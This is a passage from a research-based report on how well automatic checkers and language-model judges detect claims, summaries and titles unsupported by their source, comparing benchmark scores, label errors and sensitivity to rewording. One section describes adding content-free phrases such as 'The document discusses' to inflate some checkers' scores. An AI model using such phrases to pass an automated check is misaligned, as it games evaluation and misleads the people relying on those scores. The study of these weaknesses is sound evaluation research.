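The better of their two models identified the error type, or the absence of an error, with an average accuracy of 92% across the seven categories, compared with 65% for GPT-4o with one example in its prompt. But the test summaries came from the same process as the training data. On FRANK, a collection of errors that real summarization systems made, the task was only to detect whether there was an error. The model's balanced accuracy was 77.2%, practically the same as the 77.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model with one example in its prompt.

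Writing out the evidence and reasons seems to have been essential for naming errors. When the researchers trained one of the models without evidence, explanations, corrections or sentence-by-sentence analysis, its accuracy on their own test fell from 91% to 21%.

### Decision models

Decision models, which several companies released in 2026, produce no explanations. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, TypeSafe's JEV, works. The user supplies the material, a question in ordinary language and the allowed answers, and JEV returns a probability for each answer. For example, an auditor could supply the coffee report and the causal title, ask whether the report establishes the title's claim, and allow "yes" and "no". JEV might return 0.3 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no".

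An ordinary entailment model has a fixed set of labels whose meaning it learned from its training data. With a decision model, the auditor can write a specific question, such as whether the title states a cause where the source reports only a correlation. JEV also accepts ordered levels as answers. An auditor could have it rate the title and the source separately on a scale from "no causal claim" to "definite causal claim", and flag any title rated higher than its source.

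JEV had a median response time of 0.15 seconds and cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with 1.9 seconds and about $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Li, Miao and colleagues found that JEV was nearly as accurate as GPT-6 when the answer could be read directly off the text. It was within about two points of GPT-6 when judging whether evidence supported short answers to questions. It fell behind by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where a model has to work out the answer.

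Checking a title can take calculation or expert knowledge as well as reading. If the title says 1,120 and the source says 112, the text alone is enough to find the mismatch. If a source reports that 41 of 112 coffee drinkers fell, checking the title "More than a third of coffee drinkers fell" takes a calculation. Judging a title that makes a causal claim could also take expert knowledge if the source describes a study's design without saying what that design can show.

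The probabilities help identify which cases need further checking. When JEV gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9, it was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 94.4% for GPT-6 on the same items. Li, Miao and colleagues therefore accepted JEV's confident answers and sent the others to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of AI responses, where the task was to pick the better one, this was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 for everything and cost 41% as much. The best cutoff may differ for titles, so an auditor would need some labeled examples to set it.

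An editor can't tell from a probability which word to change. Hobbs and Hinson address this by splitting a claim into parts, running two decision models on each part, and storing every answer so that a person can see where the claim failed. A separate rule compares the numbers in the claim with those in the source. A third, general-purpose model also checks the claim unless both decision models classify it as supported with high confidence. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models detect it. This reduces false alarms, but an overstatement that only one model detects can pass.

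## How accurate are the best checkers, and what do benchmark scores hide?

The best checkers average about 79.5% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for checking claims against a source. Most do considerably worse on the benchmark's news summaries. Checkers with nearly equal scores often flag different claims. The benchmark's labels are wrong or debatable often enough to account for a good part of the remaining error.

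### What LLM-AggreFact contains

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact in 2024 as a collection of ten existing datasets, and its maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth. Each item has a source, a claim and a human verdict on whether the source supports it. The test set has 29,320 claims.

| Dataset | Origin of the claims | Claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 558 | 10% |
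| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 358 | 69% |
| REVEAL | AI answers to questions | 1,710 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | AI answers to questions | 1,566 | 76% |
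| ExpertQA | AI answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Long AI answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| RAGTruth | AI summaries, answers and descriptions of data | 16,371 | 8% |

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* credits all the labels to expert annotators. That seems too generous, because two of the datasets come from AggreFact, which *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) describes as crowd-sourced, with labels that other annotators often could not reproduce.

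The leaderboard calculates a checker's balanced accuracy on each dataset and averages the eleven results equally. RAGTruth therefore counts for one eleventh of the score, though it contains 56% of the claims. AggreFact-CNN has the same weight but only 57 unsupported claims, so missing one of them lowers a checker's score 22 times as much as missing one of RAGTruth's 1,269.

None of the datasets consists of titles. AggreFact-XSum is the closest because its summaries are one sentence long. AggreFact-CNN summaries average 3.2 sentences, and each summary has a single label, so one wrong detail is enough for the whole summary to be labeled unsupported. The summaries in both datasets came from older systems built only for summarizing. RAGTruth includes news summaries by general-purpose models such as GPT-4, but the leaderboard has no separate score for them.

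### Standings in November 2026

Hobbs and Hinson copied the scores of the six leading systems from the leaderboard on November 9 and rechecked them on November 15. All six are decision models. Bespoke Labs makes the two nimble models, Cloudflare makes Clef, Perplexity makes Decider, TypeSafe makes JEV, and Liquid AI makes d1-ultra. The last column shows Hobbs and Hinson's results for GauntletScore, which they sell.

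| Dataset | nimble-v4-max | Clef | Decider v1.2 | JEV | d1-ultra | nimble-v4 | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 79.5 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 79.51 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 67.6 | 67.3 | 65.5 | 67.2 | 63.9 | 67.8 | 76.45 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 78.6 | 75.7 | 77.9 | 75.5 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 74.95 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 73.3 | 75.3 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 74.74 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 82.4 | 81.1 | 80.3 | 83.7 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 80.38 |
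| WiCE | 87.1 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 81.94 |
| REVEAL | 89.0 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 91.6 | 88.6 | 90.63 |
| ClaimVerify | 75.9 | 78.6 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 71.4 | 77.52 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 80.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.1 | 80.89 |
| ExpertQA | 60.4 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 59.98 |
| LFQA | 89.0 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 89.33 |
| RAGTruth | 90.5 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 87.84 |

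*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reports an average of 77.4% on this benchmark for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the leading small checker at the time. The best average has since risen by only about two points, while language models in general have improved greatly.

Scores depend far more on the type of text than on which of these systems is used. The top five decision models average within one point of each other, but nimble-v4-max alone ranges from 60.4% on ExpertQA to 90.5% on RAGTruth. On the two AggreFact datasets, the closest to titles and short news summaries, the six decision models average only 71% to 73%. Their accuracy on news headlines is probably closer to this range than to 79.5%, although the AggreFact summaries are old.

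### GauntletScore against its own parts

GauntletScore, described earlier, checks the parts of a claim with two decision models and usually a third, general-purpose model. Hobbs and Hinson fixed its rules before the test and ran the test set once. It averaged 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.47% to 80.53%, which includes nimble-v4-max's average of 79.45%. If GauntletScore had missed one more of the 57 unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN, its average would have dropped by 0.08 points, putting it behind nimble-v4-max.

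Hobbs and Hinson also measured each decision model on its own. The table gives the percentage of supported claims kept, followed by the percentage of unsupported claims caught.

| Dataset | Decision model A | Decision model B | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 97 / 37 | 98 / 33 | 95 / 58 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 76 / 75 | 85 / 62 | 65 / 85 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 98 / 47 | 97 / 43 | 91 / 58 |
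| ExpertQA | 70 / 51 | 63 / 57 | 60 / 60 |
| RAGTruth | 93 / 79 | 92 / 83 | 85 / 91 |
| Average of all eleven | 89 / 67 | 88 / 66 | 82 / 77 |

The keep rate averages about 89% and the catch rate about 67%, but both vary widely between datasets. By the benchmark's labels, both decision models accepted about two thirds of the unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN. On the one-sentence summaries of AggreFact-XSum, model A missed a quarter of the unsupported claims and rejected nearly a quarter of the supported ones.

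The balance between the two rates depends partly on the cutoff. Hobbs and Hinson counted a claim as supported if a decision model gave it a probability of at least 0.5. With a higher cutoff, they would have caught more unsupported claims but also rejected more supported ones. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) report seeing people use the default cutoff of 0.5 without checking whether it suits their task.

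GauntletScore's best result is 76.45% on AggreFact-CNN, where the next best system on the leaderboard, an older checker called FactCG, has 70.1%. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, compared with 21 for model A. With so few claims, the interval around GauntletScore's result runs from 69.8% to 83.0%, so even this lead is uncertain. The lead may also be of little use for checking titles. GauntletScore was right and model A wrong on 15 of the dataset's claims, and in eight of those the difference came from reading a long summary one sentence at a time. On the one-sentence summaries of AggreFact-XSum, GauntletScore did worse than all six decision models and rejected 35% of the supported claims.

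The general-purpose model that GauntletScore consults did about as well judging claims alone as the full system did. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the model scored 79.6% and the full system 80.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. An auditor might still prefer the full system because it stores the evidence behind each verdict.

Even a simple check is hard to make reliable. GauntletScore's rule for comparing numbers decided 136 claims, and in 107 of them it rejected a claim that the annotators considered supported. If a rule like this only looked for matching figures, it could presumably reject a title with "more than 100" because the source has "112".

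### Similar scores, different mistakes

Godbole and Jia re-examined five checkers on LLM-AggreFact's validation claims, which they divided into 14 datasets by counting the four parts of RAGTruth separately. The two best checkers, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 77.4% and 76.2%. To see whether these two found the same problems, Godbole and Jia calculated how many of the claims flagged by at least one were flagged by both. This overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 datasets and below 65% on nine. For example, if two checkers each flag 100 titles and 60 of those are the same, the overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43%.

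An editor who relied only on a checker's flags could therefore correct very different titles depending on which of the two checkers they used. The flags overlapped least on datasets with few unsupported claims, and titles from a good model are likely to have few as well.

GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had the same balanced accuracy on ExpertQA but tended to make opposite mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo kept 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's rates were nearly the reverse. Each checker's two rates differed by more than 20 points on seven of the 14 datasets. A checker can be lenient on one kind of text and strict on another, so its average rates may not reflect how it handles titles.

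Newer models have the same problem. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested JEV and GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims from the benchmark's development set, 45 from each dataset. JEV scored 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra 73.8%, but they disagreed on 15.2% of the claims. JEV accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who mainly wants to stop overstated titles would therefore prefer GPT-6 Astra, although JEV was right slightly more often when the two disagreed (41 claims to 34).

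JEV's score in this study is more than five points below its leaderboard score. The two evaluations used different claims and instructions, and with 45 claims per dataset the scores are very noisy. The sample had only four unsupported claims from RAGTruth, so missing one took 12.5 points off that dataset's balanced accuracy. When Do Rosario and Atef pooled all the claims instead of averaging over datasets, JEV's balanced accuracy was 79.3%. Changing only the averaging method moved the score by six points, which is more than most of the differences developers advertise.

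In the same study, sending JEV's least confident verdicts to GPT-6 Astra worked no better than sending the same share of claims at random, so JEV's probabilities may not help decide which claims need a second opinion. The sample of 495 claims is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Earlier evidence for this kind of routing came from picking the better of two AI responses, which is a different task from checking whether a source supports a claim.

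These scores don't show which kinds of error a checker can recognize, because LLM-AggreFact labels a claim only as supported or unsupported. Bai and colleagues tested GPT-5 on both detecting errors and identifying their type. It had a balanced accuracy of 76.5% at detecting errors in real summaries, but an average accuracy of 49% at choosing among six error types and "no error" in a separate set of summaries. It correctly named one in six of the errors that reversed a relationship such as cause and effect. GPT-5 may have detected some of the errors it failed to name, and it also reported errors in most of the summaries that had none. Still, a checker could raise its benchmark score by getting better at catching wrong names and numbers while remaining poor at detecting causal overstatement.

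### Estimating how often a model makes errors

Researchers often use a checker to estimate what share of a model's claims are unsupported, as Vectara's leaderboard does for whole summaries. One might hope that mistakes about single claims would cancel out over thousands of claims. They do so only in special cases. If a share *e* of the claims is unsupported, *c* is the catch rate and *k* is the keep rate, then the checker will flag

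e × c + (1 − e) × (1 − k)

of the claims. The first term is the unsupported claims that it catches and the second is its false alarms. With a catch rate of 67% and a keep rate of 89%, the result is correct only when 25% of the claims are unsupported. Below that, the checker reports too high a rate, as in the earlier example where 5% came out as about 14%. Above it, the checker reports too low a rate, for instance 39% when the true rate is 50%.

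The share of claims a checker flags can be a misleading estimate of the share that are unsupported. On TofuEval-MediaS, 24% of claims are unsupported, compared with 8% on RAGTruth, but the published rates for decision model A imply that it flagged about 13% in each. Someone who relied on it would conclude that the two sets of text were equally faithful, although one had three times the error rate of the other. On AggreFact-XSum, its estimate would have been almost exactly right (49%) even though a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, because the 68 unsupported claims it missed were offset by 67 supported claims it wrongly flagged.

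When Godbole and Jia used checkers to estimate the error rates of the AI systems that wrote the claims, some estimates were too high and others too low. On TofuEval-MediaS, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but three underestimated every system's error rate and two overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates were up to 12.9 percentage points too low for single claims and up to 29.8 points too low for whole responses, which count as unsupported if any of their claims is. On RAGTruth, the checkers consistently overestimated the error rates.

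Comparisons between systems were more reliable but still imperfect. Godbole and Jia tested whether checkers could identify which pairs of systems differed significantly. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 20%. In these cases, the checkers either missed a real difference or reported one where the human labels showed none. No checker ranked a system as better when the human labels showed it was significantly worse. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone choosing between two models for writing titles, although most of the systems were too similar for the labels to separate.

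### How much of the error is in the labels?

The meaning of a 79.5% score depends on how often the labels are wrong. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* reports a manual check of AggreFact summaries on which GPT-4 had disagreed with the label. The check found that at least 6% of the dataset's labels were wrong.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, carried out a broader check. They took 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact, and proceeded as follows:

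1. Four language models judged each claim and gave their reasons. The researchers set aside the claims on which at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three AI judges examined the reasons. One checked that they covered every important part of the claim, one that they fitted the verdict, and one that each step was sound. This left 344 claims on which a model had made a plausible case against the label.
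3. Two of the researchers examined each of these claims and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether the claim was debatable.

They concluded that 117 of the labels were wrong (6.7% of the full sample) and 159 claims were ambiguous (9.1%). The model had clearly made a mistake in only 68 of the 344 cases.

In one ambiguous claim from AggreFact-CNN, the summary called a football team the "Red Devils" and the article called it "United". Anyone who knows that both names refer to Manchester United would accept the summary, but the article alone doesn't establish that they are the same team. Other ambiguous claims rounded 1,000.3 to 1,000 or gave a person's full name when the source didn't. The two researchers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the claims they examined, so even careful people would not get a perfect score.

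Suppose these rates applied to a benchmark with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. A checker that judged every clear case correctly and matched the label on half of the ambiguous claims would score about 89%. By this rough calculation, the labels on ambiguous claims would account for about half of the 20 points that the best checkers lose.

The true share could be higher or lower. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their rates to the full datasets, because they first removed many claims, including ones that a language model had classified as ambiguous or impossible to verify. They also checked a label only when at least one of four models' answers differed from it, so they would have missed any wrong label that matched all four answers. On the other hand, the researchers read the model's argument before deciding, which may have made them too willing to agree with it.

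Scores changed considerably when Seo and colleagues corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous claims. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7% to 85.4% on macro F1, here the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B rose only from 73.4% to 81.2% and fell from second to fifth place among nine checkers. Some improvement was inevitable, since they had changed or removed labels that language models disputed. This may also have favored o1 over the specialized checker, because o1 probably has more in common with the four models that raised the objections. Even so, the ranking changed enough that a lead of one or two points on the original labels is weak evidence that one checker is better.

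The corrections affected some datasets much more than others. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21. If the 57 unsupported claims in the test set have similar problems, many of the summaries counted as misses for the decision models were acceptable or debatable, and GauntletScore's lead on that dataset may partly reflect agreement with bad labels. In AggreFact-XSum, the number only fell from 50 to 49, so the scores on one-sentence summaries are probably more trustworthy. ExpertQA, where every leading system scores about 60%, had the most ambiguous claims of the eleven datasets, and its unsupported claims fell from 50 to 29, so the labels seem at least partly responsible for its low scores.

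### What a judge's score leaves out

Some errors may arise when a language model converts its assessment into a score. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, investigated this with two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. Each model rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Consistency, the criterion closest to faithfulness, measures whether a summary contradicts its source.

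The researchers recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, just before it gave a rating. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features, and selected a few dozen features that were unusually common in summaries that experts had rated either well or badly. They fitted a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the experts' ratings from those features. They selected the features and fitted the probe using 1,280 summaries, and tested it on the other 320.

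The table shows agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and negative numbers mean systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma 3's rating | Gemma 3 probe | Qwen 3.5's rating | Qwen 3.5 probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

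The probes agreed with the experts better than the ratings did in seven of the eight cases. On consistency, the probes did clearly better for Qwen 3.5 but worse for Gemma 3, the one exception, so the evidence on faithfulness is split. The large improvement on fluency may be due to the instructions, which told the models to look for formatting problems. All the summaries were in lowercase, so the models may have marked them down for something the experts ignored.

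The probes also had an advantage because they learned from the experts' ratings, while the models had only written instructions. Haldar and colleagues tested this by fitting a probe to the models' rating output as well. That improved agreement but did not close the gap, which suggests that the activations contained additional information. The study doesn't show that the models use this information when they choose a rating. To build such a probe for titles, an auditor would need an open model and expert-rated titles. The auditor could also use those titles to choose a better cutoff for an ordinary checker.

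## What happens to the checkers when the same content is reworded?

Rewording a claim can change a checker's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. A checker may reject a faithful title because its words differ from the source's, or accept an unsupported title because it repeats them. Researchers have found both mistakes in checkers from 2024 and earlier. General-purpose language models give more consistent verdicts on reworded text, but they sometimes rely on information from their training instead of the source, and their scores can change when someone rewords the question.

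One simple measure of copying is the share of adjacent word pairs in a title that are also adjacent in the source. The table shows this share for titles of the report on coffee and falls, including one new title that paraphrases the finding.

| Title | Supported? | Word pairs found in the report |
|---|---|---|
| People over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | Yes | 9 of 9 |
| Over-60s who had coffee every day fell less often | Yes | 0 of 8 |
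| 1,120 people over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | No | 9 of 10 |
| People who drank coffee daily had fewer falls | No | 6 of 7 |
| Daily coffee cut falls among people over 60 | No | 2 of 7 |

A checker that relied on shared wording would reject the faithful paraphrase and accept the title with the wrong number. It would reject the causal title, but only because its words differ from the report's. The title "Coffee was the cause: people over 60 who drank coffee daily had fewer falls" makes the same mistake, but 12 of its 13 word pairs come from the report.

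### Word overlap and verdicts

Godbole and Jia calculated this share for the claims in LLM-AggreFact's validation set. They grouped the datasets by task, divided each group's claims into five bins from least to most overlap, and compared the checkers' keep and catch rates across the bins.

On summaries and long answers to questions, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording overlapped most with the source. All five checkers also often rejected heavily paraphrased claims that the annotators had accepted as supported.

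This pattern doesn't prove that the checkers rely on word overlap. An unsupported claim that copies most of its words from the source may have only one wrong detail, which anyone could miss. A supported claim that shares few words with its source may require more inference, so annotators may also disagree about it more. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the wording but not the content, as later experiments in this section do.

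Whatever the cause, an auditor relying on these checkers would flag AI systems that paraphrase well too often, and would often miss a title that copies a sentence but changes one important word. The five checkers were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck, all from 2024, so the figures may not apply to the decision models that now lead the benchmark.

Summaries from newer models can also get low scores from a small entailment model. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. The entailment model's average probability that a summary sentence followed from the record was only 0.16 to 0.25. One annotator rated 51 outputs for unsupported claims, and these ratings had essentially no correlation with the entailment scores (−0.06).

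Williams's explanation for this is that entailment measures only whether a sentence is consistent with the source, so a plausible invention can get a normal score. But a claim that the record doesn't mention is neutral, so its entailment probability should be low. The problem therefore seems to be this particular model, which had to compare ordinary prose with a record of database fields. The study didn't vary the wording, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from paraphrasing.

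### Splitting a long source into chunks

Different wording also causes problems when a title combines words from distant parts of its source. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on the same documents split into chunks of about 500 words, accepting a claim if any chunk supported it. The table gives results for documents longer than 500 words.

| Dataset | Keep rate, whole document | Keep rate, chunks | Catch rate, whole document | Catch rate, chunks |
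|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 84% | 63% | 87% | 91% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 91% | 82% | 64% | 70% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 92% | 83% | 24% | 38% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 74% | 68% | 65% | 70% |

Chunking made the checker stricter even though it gave more chances for a false match, so the loss of context must have mattered more. On most datasets, chunking had much the same effect as raising the cutoff, and balanced accuracy changed by about three points or less. On WiCE, balanced accuracy fell by almost nine points.

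Godbole and Jia identified the claims most at risk by comparing each claim's word overlap with the whole document to its overlap with the best single chunk. A claim that overlapped more with the whole document probably drew on several chunks. On 8 of 11 datasets, chunking changed the verdict on more than 10% of such claims from supported to unsupported. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%.

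If a checker has to split sources, an auditor could use the same comparison to find titles that combine facts from distant pages, and then have a person check those titles.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) reports a similar effect with human-written summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments. The study scored each summary sentence against the most similar sentences in the judgment and kept the highest score. MiniCheck averaged 0.47 when given each retrieved sentence alone and 0.60 when also given the two sentences on either side. It averaged 0.84 in the main experiment, where it could process the full judgment. AlignScore rose from 0.36 to 0.64 with the extra sentences, while SummaC hardly changed.

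Broad claims may be especially hard to check this way. In the legal summaries, and to a lesser extent in story summaries, sentences that resembled many parts of the source scored lower than sentences about one specific point. In summaries of computer science papers, broad sentences often scored higher, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point. Mujahid and colleagues had no human verdicts on these sentences, so some of the low scores could be correct. The result still matters for titles, because a title often makes the broadest claim in the text.

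### Real corrections and harmless edits

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested more directly whether checkers respond to content or wording. They used six checkers:

- SummaC's trained version
- AlignScore
- MiniCheck
- UniEval, a trained model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text's quality
- QuestEval, which generates questions about a summary and its source and compares the answers
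- GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that asked for a consistency score

The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict human verdicts from simple features, including word overlap, shared names, sentence similarity and how much shorter the summary was than its source. They called a summary easy if the network was confidently right, hard if it was confidently wrong, and medium if it was unsure. All six checkers did best on the easy summaries and worse on the hard ones. Performance fell most for QuestEval and SummaC.

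Part of this drop would occur even with a perfect checker. If a human label is wrong and the network predicts the right verdict, the summary counts as a confident mistake and goes into the hard group. Wrong labels are therefore concentrated in that group, and Seo and colleagues found them to be fairly common in these datasets.

The next experiment avoided this problem by comparing versions of the same summary. Each original contained an error, which people had corrected with as few changes as possible. The researchers also had a GPT-4 model make eight kinds of harmless edit to the original, such as paraphrasing it, replacing words with synonyms or reordering its sentences. A good checker's score should rise after the correction and stay about the same after the other edits.

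Only GPT-4o-mini consistently distinguished real corrections from irrelevant edits. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. The other four checkers gave much higher scores when an edit added an irrelevant sentence from the source and left the original error in place, and the increase was often as large as for a real correction.

For SummaC and AlignScore, this is partly because they average their sentence scores, so a copied sentence's high score offsets a faulty sentence's low one. An auditor who checks abstracts can avoid this by using the lowest sentence score instead of the average.

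MiniCheck and UniEval scores also often fell when an edit used "not" to express the same meaning. For example, one edit changed a sentence saying that an author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day to say that the author did not realize it was not on that day. The researchers checked only some of the edits by hand, so a few may have changed the meaning.

### The same edits on long documents

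About a year later, Mujahid and colleagues repeated seven of the eight edits, all except sentence reordering, on long documents. They used summaries of 260 science fiction stories, 351 court judgments and 100 computer science papers, with sources averaging between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens. GPT-4o made the edits, and six checkers scored the summaries before and after. The checkers were the trained and simpler versions of SummaC, AlignScore, UniEval, the newer Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, and BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model would be to generate the summary from the source.

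The table shows average scores for the legal summaries, where the edits had the largest effects.

| Edit | MiniCheck | UniEval | AlignScore | SummaC (trained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Synonyms | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Simpler sentences | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Less varied vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
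| More concise | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant source sentence added | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Negation | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, AlignScore would accept the average legal summary as written but reject it after a paraphrase. MiniCheck and UniEval scores barely changed after most edits. Mujahid and colleagues rank these two checkers as the most robust overall and describe AlignScore and the simpler version of SummaC as particularly unreliable. BARTScore's scores also changed little in absolute terms, but they were low to begin with.

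I think the edits are mostly to blame for how badly the two leaders appear to do on negation. When the researchers compared the edited summaries with the originals, an entailment model judged that 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated versions contradicted the original, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. The researchers argue that a negated sentence can look contradictory by itself while the whole summary keeps its meaning. But the meaning changes in their own example, where the original summary says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics and the edited version says that they do not. A checker should give that version a lower score, so MiniCheck's drop from 0.84 to 0.40 may be correct behavior.

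The high ranking of MiniCheck and UniEval also calls for some caution. Averages can hide large changes, because a rise in one summary's score cancels a fall in another's. When Mujahid and colleagues measured the size of each change regardless of direction, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck were the least stable checkers on the story summaries, although the faulty negations probably contributed to this. Stable scores also aren't necessarily accurate. A checker that gave every summary 0.8 would pass this test perfectly, and the study had no human verdicts to measure accuracy against.

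The other edits provide better evidence. In both studies, SummaC and AlignScore scores changed after edits that shouldn't matter. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the source had a less consistent effect on MiniCheck, lowering its average score on legal summaries but raising it on the other two datasets.

Entailment models have a similar weakness outside summarization. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) tested models on whether a new sentence makes a conclusion more or less believable, using several paraphrases of each new sentence. The models were less consistent across paraphrases than they could have been at their level of accuracy. An auditor can run a similar test by taking a sample of titles, having people write a few faithful paraphrases of each, and checking whether the checker's verdict changes.

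### Adding a phrase that contains no information

Some checkers give a summary a higher score when someone adds a phrase unrelated to its content. Ramprasad and Wallace took the 20% of summaries that each checker scored highest and looked for word pairs that were unusually common in them. This search led to the fragment "The document discusses". They also wrote a phrase asserting that the summary agreed with the source.

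By themselves, these phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 points on average, about as much as a real correction did. The increase was often larger than the difference between summaries from large models, such as GPT-4, and those from small ones. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed.

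The table shows some of the most striking examples, which the researchers describe as cherry-picked.

| Checker | Summary | Original score | Score with added phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 was released in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| UniEval | Byte Pair Encoding offers benefits in terms of confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.74 |
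| MiniCheck | Water exhibits a phenomenon known as "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.49 |

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because SummaC gave the second phrase a score of 0.99 even though it says nothing about the source's subject. The score may be high because the phrase is about documents and summaries in general, so a source is unlikely to contradict it.

Few people would put "The document discusses" in a title, but headlines often include "study finds" or "report says". The experiment didn't test these phrases, but they could affect older checkers similarly. An auditor could easily test this by adding and removing the words and comparing the scores. All the vulnerable checkers date from 2024 or earlier. The long-document study didn't repeat this part of the experiment, but GPT-4o-mini's success suggests that newer language models would also resist such phrases.

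### When the judge already knows the answer

GPT-4o-mini was the steadiest of the six checkers, but like any language model used as a judge, it may rely on facts it learned during training instead of the source. It would then be judging whether a claim is true (factuality) instead of whether the source supports it (faithfulness).

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with claims from Wikipedia. Each claim came with a document that supported it and a false version with one detail changed. They gave GPT-4o-mini each document and compared its scores for the supported and unsupported versions of the claim.

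GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim higher than the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the document was accurate, and in 3.1% when the document was false and the unsupported claim was true. The gap between its average scores for supported and unsupported claims was also narrower when the document was false, which makes it harder to choose one cutoff for all sources.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in 13 judges that graded answers to factual questions. Each judge got a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate matched the reference. The researchers then replaced the correct reference with either a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name, or a plausible wrong answer. The judges only had to compare two answers, so the switch shouldn't have mattered.

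The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the judges lost. The ranges cover four sets of questions.

| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14–60 | 0–13 |
| GPT-4o | 27–49 | 8–22 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13–49 | 1–19 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 2–14 | 0–4 |
| GPT-5 | 0–3 | 0–1 |

The judges did worst when the candidate matched the wrong reference, because they often rejected the candidate anyway. When the new reference was an answer the judge believed, the loss almost disappeared. This strongly suggests that the judges were using their own knowledge and were not just confused by the task.

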